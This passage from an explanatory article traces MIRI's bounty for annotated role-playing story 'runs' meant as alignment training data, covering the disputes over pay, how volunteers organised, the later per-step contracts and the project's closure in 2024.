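| Fernandez's offer to write | $1 | 0.3 cents | $500 |

The monthly figures depend on MIRI's guess about how fast authors would write. To finish in two months, an author working 21 days a month would have to write about 24 steps, or 7,000 words, a day. Someone half as fast would earn $2,500 a month at the lower rate, before the organiser took anything. The complaint seems reasonable for the hundred runs. It is weaker for the first ten, where even the slower author would earn $5,000 a month, provided MIRI accepted the run.

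Fernandez thought the work sounded fun and said he would "happily do a dollar per step" if he had to play only one of the two roles. He suggested himself as dungeon master, the player who writes nearly all the text. At that rate, an organiser could have hired dungeon masters for all hundred runs for $100,000. But one enthusiast's offer doesn't show that a hundred people would accept the same rate, or that he would still enjoy the work after 900 steps.

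He addressed the offer to anyone able to try for the million, because he didn't think he had the management experience or spare time to do so himself. Another reader volunteered to write in either role but also doubted they could lead a project. Someone else expected to find 10 to 20 good storytellers among role-players and students looking for casual summer work, and was happy to direct them to whoever took charge.

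### A prize for one organiser

Another commenter found the contest "really off-putting" because it seemed adversarial and winner-take-all, encouraging people to look out for themselves even though a role-playing story is naturally a joint effort. The commenter wondered whether Soares and Yudkowsky expected cooperation to fail.

MIRI replied that it would pay for the first ten runs as they arrived, and that the money might go to more than one group. It might also ask several groups to contribute to the later hundred, so cooperation between them would hardly be a problem. But much of the purpose of the first ten was to find executives or groups that could scale up and that MIRI might employ again. MIRI would not get this if everybody wrote ten runs together and then disbanded.

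The complaint was largely mistaken about the first $200,000, since ten different groups could each have won a prize. It was more accurate about the $1 million, which would go to a single organiser unless others did about as well at about the same time. Another commenter defended that arrangement, arguing that the best entrant in a contest to scale something up often does far better than the rest, and that MIRI would find it easier to deal with one distributor than with a hundred authors.

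MIRI's answer also shows how its two aims could conflict. Ten runs from a temporary alliance of volunteers would have been as good for training a model as ten from a company, but much less useful for finding someone to run MIRI's next project.

Volunteers started to cooperate anyway. A LessWrong user called plex set up a Discord server where writers and organisers could meet, and the commenter who had complained about the contest gave up a Facebook group in favour of it. Plex didn't want any of the prize money, but was open to someone else taking a management fee. The server's members also needed a fair way to divide a prize among many contributors. Plex's leading idea was to adapt "eigenkarma", a scoring system in which approval from highly rated people counts for more. MIRI later sent new authors to the server, where they could ask questions of MIRI staff and other writers.

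Other readers suggested that an organiser could recruit by approaching a creative writing professor, advertising on role-playing forums, or hiring freelancers cheaply and filtering them with a series of tests, starting with a multiple-choice quiz that a computer could mark. Another suggestion was to encourage many individuals to try for the $20,000 prizes, with an agreement in advance that those who succeeded would join up to try for the $1 million prize and split it in proportion to their work.

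One reader saw a more basic obstacle to recruiting role-players: they wouldn't understand the announcement. It was written for people who knew about AI, and used phrases such as "suffix window" and "log loss". The reader proposed a short version in plain English that would begin by offering to pay dungeon masters for transcripts of their games, with a record of their thinking, so that MIRI could train algorithms to think in the same way. The format, the steps for applying and the pay would follow.

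### From prizes to contracts

MIRI published an FAQ in December 2021 and revised it on 7 January 2022. MIRI now offered $20 a step for partial runs that were good enough, for at least the first 5,000 steps it received. This was the same rate as $20,000 for a 1,000-step run, but authors no longer had to finish a run to be paid.

The first such payment came that month. In a comment on So8res's copy of the announcement, Rob Bensinger reported that a team led by LessWrong user Vanilla_cabs had submitted the first partial run to meet MIRI's standard. The 266-step run earned $5,320. The team was still extending it, and Bensinger expected the final version to be much longer.

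With the team's permission, he shared the run as an example for others. It was an outsider's work that had passed, and until then authors had only MIRI's own samples to go by. Vanilla_cabs also offered paid advice to other authors. An author could now pay a competitor for help, so the project was not quite the every-man-for-himself contest that the earlier commenter had feared. MIRI advertised the questions and the example in its newsletter in early 2022.

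By early 2023 MIRI had a much plainer page of instructions. It explained what a dungeon master and a player do, and said the story could be fantasy, science fiction or mundane, and needn't be especially interesting. It also went through several steps in detail. In one, the player types only "get closer", and the dungeon master has to work out who is approaching what, decides that the hero would be cautious, and writes the outcome to fit. The page marked the different kinds of thought with colours and underlining instead of the announcement's parentheses and square brackets. All this was close to what the reader who wanted plain English had proposed, though it's unclear whether that comment had any influence.

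The page also described new payment terms. MIRI offered $100 for reading the guidelines and submitting six to eight steps, plus a summary of less than a page of how the story might continue. If the reviewers liked the result, the applicant could write five more steps for $50 and get detailed feedback. Successful applicants then received a contract at $10 a step, paid every month or every 100 steps.

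This trial greatly reduced the risk of writing a whole run without being paid. An author would now learn after about 2,000 words whether MIRI was interested, and the first steps paid $12.50 to $16.67 each, more than the contract rate. MIRI still had sole discretion over payment.

*Open Thread 262*, a weekly discussion post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with LessWrong readers, carried a notice that was shorter than any of MIRI's own descriptions. It asked for "a very specific type of RPG-style story with careful explanations", offered $100 for good first attempts and said MIRI might hire people to write more.

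On 14 March 2023 MIRI ended the $20,000 prizes and set the rate for all new runs at $10 a step. Runs that it had approved for full production before January 2023 kept their existing rate. For new authors, pay for a complete run fell from $20,000 to $10,000. At 300 words a step, that is 3.3 cents a word, the same rate that the commenter had called too low, though no organiser would now take a share. MIRI didn't say in this update what would happen to the million dollars.

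The contract also supports the commenter's point about careers. Authors had to let MIRI change and reuse their runs without naming them, so a writer could spend months on a run and get no published credit for it.

By this stage MIRI was doing much of the work it had looked for an organiser to do. It had its own web application for submissions, as well as reviewers and contracts with writers. It warned applicants that the reviewers were "pretty busy dealing with submissions" and had little time for other questions. On 12 October 2023 it stopped recruiting and announced that it would reject anything submitted after that date.

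The reviewers were busy in 2023, so a lack of applicants probably wasn't holding the project back. Good applicants may still have been scarce, in which case higher pay could have helped. MIRI didn't publish how many people applied or how many passed the trial, so the complaint about pay is hard to test further.

### What authors made of it

One participant recalled the project fondly about a year after it began. A friend had brought them in to help write a run as "glowfic", fiction that several people write together in a series of online posts. The announcement was special to them because it let them take part more or less directly in an alignment project, and they wanted to hear how the project had gone since. The commenter who had expected the job to be easy, and was disappointed by the slow progress, asked whether anyone had run into obstacles.

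One author found it hard to play both roles, since real players go off script whenever they can, and compared the work to playing chess against yourself while reading a book on how to play. Another came to think that MIRI needed something different from what it had requested, because a very long document would give a language model more of what it was already good at and none of the structure it lacked.

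A glowfic thread in MIRI's format gives an idea of the finished product. It is set on a flat world where a glowing blue wall advances at walking pace and destroys whatever passes through it. People who sacrifice a body part to the wall gain magical powers. The thread reached at least 161 steps. In one of the later ones, a blacksmith examines a strangely light metal rod. The dungeon master wonders whether the smith could recognise the alloy, decides that even a partial identification would be a stretch, and then invents a melted-down mechanical arm to explain where he might have seen the alloy. These thoughts look like someone working out what to write next, which is what MIRI wanted.

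The thoughts in that step come to about 250 words, the same as MIRI's planned average, but the prompt is about 160 words instead of 50, and the whole step is around 450. An early step in the same thread, in which the hero's uncle makes light of his injuries, has only about 45 words of thoughts before the prompt and roughly 100 words in total. At a flat $20 a step, the long one would earn 4.4 cents a word and the short one about 20 cents. Paying by the step therefore rewarded authors for writing shorter thoughts, and MIRI depended on its reviewers to prevent that.

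### The missing organiser and the closure

MIRI (2024) announced in its May newsletter that it was shutting the project down. Its leaders had considered the dataset a long shot but relatively promising, and had hoped that the bounty would attract an organiser. MIRI wrote that "neither hope played out" and that the field of machine learning had moved on. A dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might not be useful more than two years later. MIRI thanked the many writers and support staff who had contributed.

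*Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org* describes how Matt and Rudolf spent about half a summer considering a company that would supply human-written data to alignment researchers. They thought the most likely gap in the market was work that needs unusually skilled people, which would include MIRI's runs. They gave up the idea after interviewing about 15 researchers. Many of the researchers spent a lot of time and effort collecting such data, but mostly because dealing with people is messy. Existing companies such as Surge also already did the job quite well.

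Their interviews were about alignment research in general, but they suggest why a capable founder might have passed up MIRI's $1 million. It was a single large order for an unusual product, and the founder would have needed other customers afterwards. Matt and Rudolf also concluded that this kind of work needs fast iteration and close communication between the researchers, the company and the writers, but MIRI hoped to find someone who would need very little of its senior staff's time. That may have been hard for anyone producing a new kind of data to a standard that Yudkowsky or his delegates would judge.

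MIRI gave two dates for the closure. In an update to the announcement, it gave 31 May 2024, which fits the newsletter, but on the instructions page it gave 31 May 2023. The earlier date must be a slip, because the same page records that MIRI stopped recruiting in October 2023, when the project would already have been closed.

MIRI doesn't appear to have published a final count of finished runs. A LessWrong commenter defending MIRI's record, in 2022 or later, wrote that the project had produced two complete runs of 1,000 steps, with more in progress, and conceded that it was "not a stunning exemplar of efficient success". Two runs would be a fifth of the first batch and less than 2% of the 110 that MIRI had originally wanted. MIRI also doesn't seem to have released the runs as a dataset or reported training a model on them. It had promised to announce its prize awards publicly, but it seems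 to have given a figure for only one payment, the $5,320 for Vanilla_cabs's team.
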